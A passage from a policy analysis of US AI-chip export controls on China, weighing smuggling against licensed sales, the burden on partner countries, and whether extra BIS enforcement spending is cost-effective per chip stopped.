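A stronger objection is that lawful sales could outweigh smuggling. Washington has approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China. If American companies delivered them all, the chips would probably add more computing power than smugglers had supplied by the end of 2025, and there would be little point in sending inspectors to Johor to look for H200s. But few have arrived so far, and Washington still does not allow Blackwell chips to be sold to China.

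Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware matters less than it used to because developers increasingly improve models through more efficient algorithms, and it gives DeepSeek as an example. Efficient algorithms reduce the number of chips a company needs for a given model, but they also let it do more with any extra chips it gets. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Wire China cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on Blackwells, which would make the company a poor example of success without smuggling.

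Partner countries bear much of the burden. Chatham House says that Washington's policy changes have made planning hard for them. Singapore responded to the November rule by defending its reputation as a trusted business hub and saying that it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Delays could also be expensive. At an annual financing cost of 8%, a one-month delay to Malaysia's roughly $30 billion of data-centre and cloud investment from the first nine months of 2026 would cost about $200 million. The real cost should be much lower, because American-owned projects need no country licence, but it would fall outside BIS's budget.

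For American companies, the main danger is still losing honest foreign customers. Losing sales to smugglers matters less while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the chips to other buyers.

### The case that it pays

In the most favourable light, enforcement is very cheap for what it protects. The administration wants to raise BIS's enforcement budget by $179 million in 2027. If the whole increase prevented only a tenth of the 280,000 chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2025, the cost would be

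$179 million ÷ 28,000 = $6,400 a chip

That is less than a third of what Hao Global agreed to pay for each chip, and much of the money would go to enforcing controls on other goods. But the 10% is only an assumption, and if the increase prevented 1% instead, the cost would be $64,000 a chip, more than the price of the chip.

CNAS estimates that the profits from three smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded BIS's entire export enforcement budget of $55 million for that year. An agency with so small a budget probably hasn't reached the point where more money achieves little. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, reasonably cautions in The Wire China that eliminating all smuggling would not be cost-effective.

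Stopping a smuggled chip bound for a military user also matters more than the chip's share of the market suggests. According to The Korea Times, prosecutors say that one of the companies owned by Shuwei Sam Shao, the newest defendant in the Supermicro case, develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. Heim thinks schemes the size of Operation Gatekeeper are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that frontier models need. But research institutes and military users can run simulations on much smaller clusters, and a few hundred chips may be enough.

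The argument for enforcement is therefore strongest for Blackwells and later chips that China cannot buy legally and cannot yet match. BIS could get more from its budget by prioritising those chips in licence reviews and inspections. If deliveries of licensed H200s grew, the agency could spend less time looking for smuggled ones.
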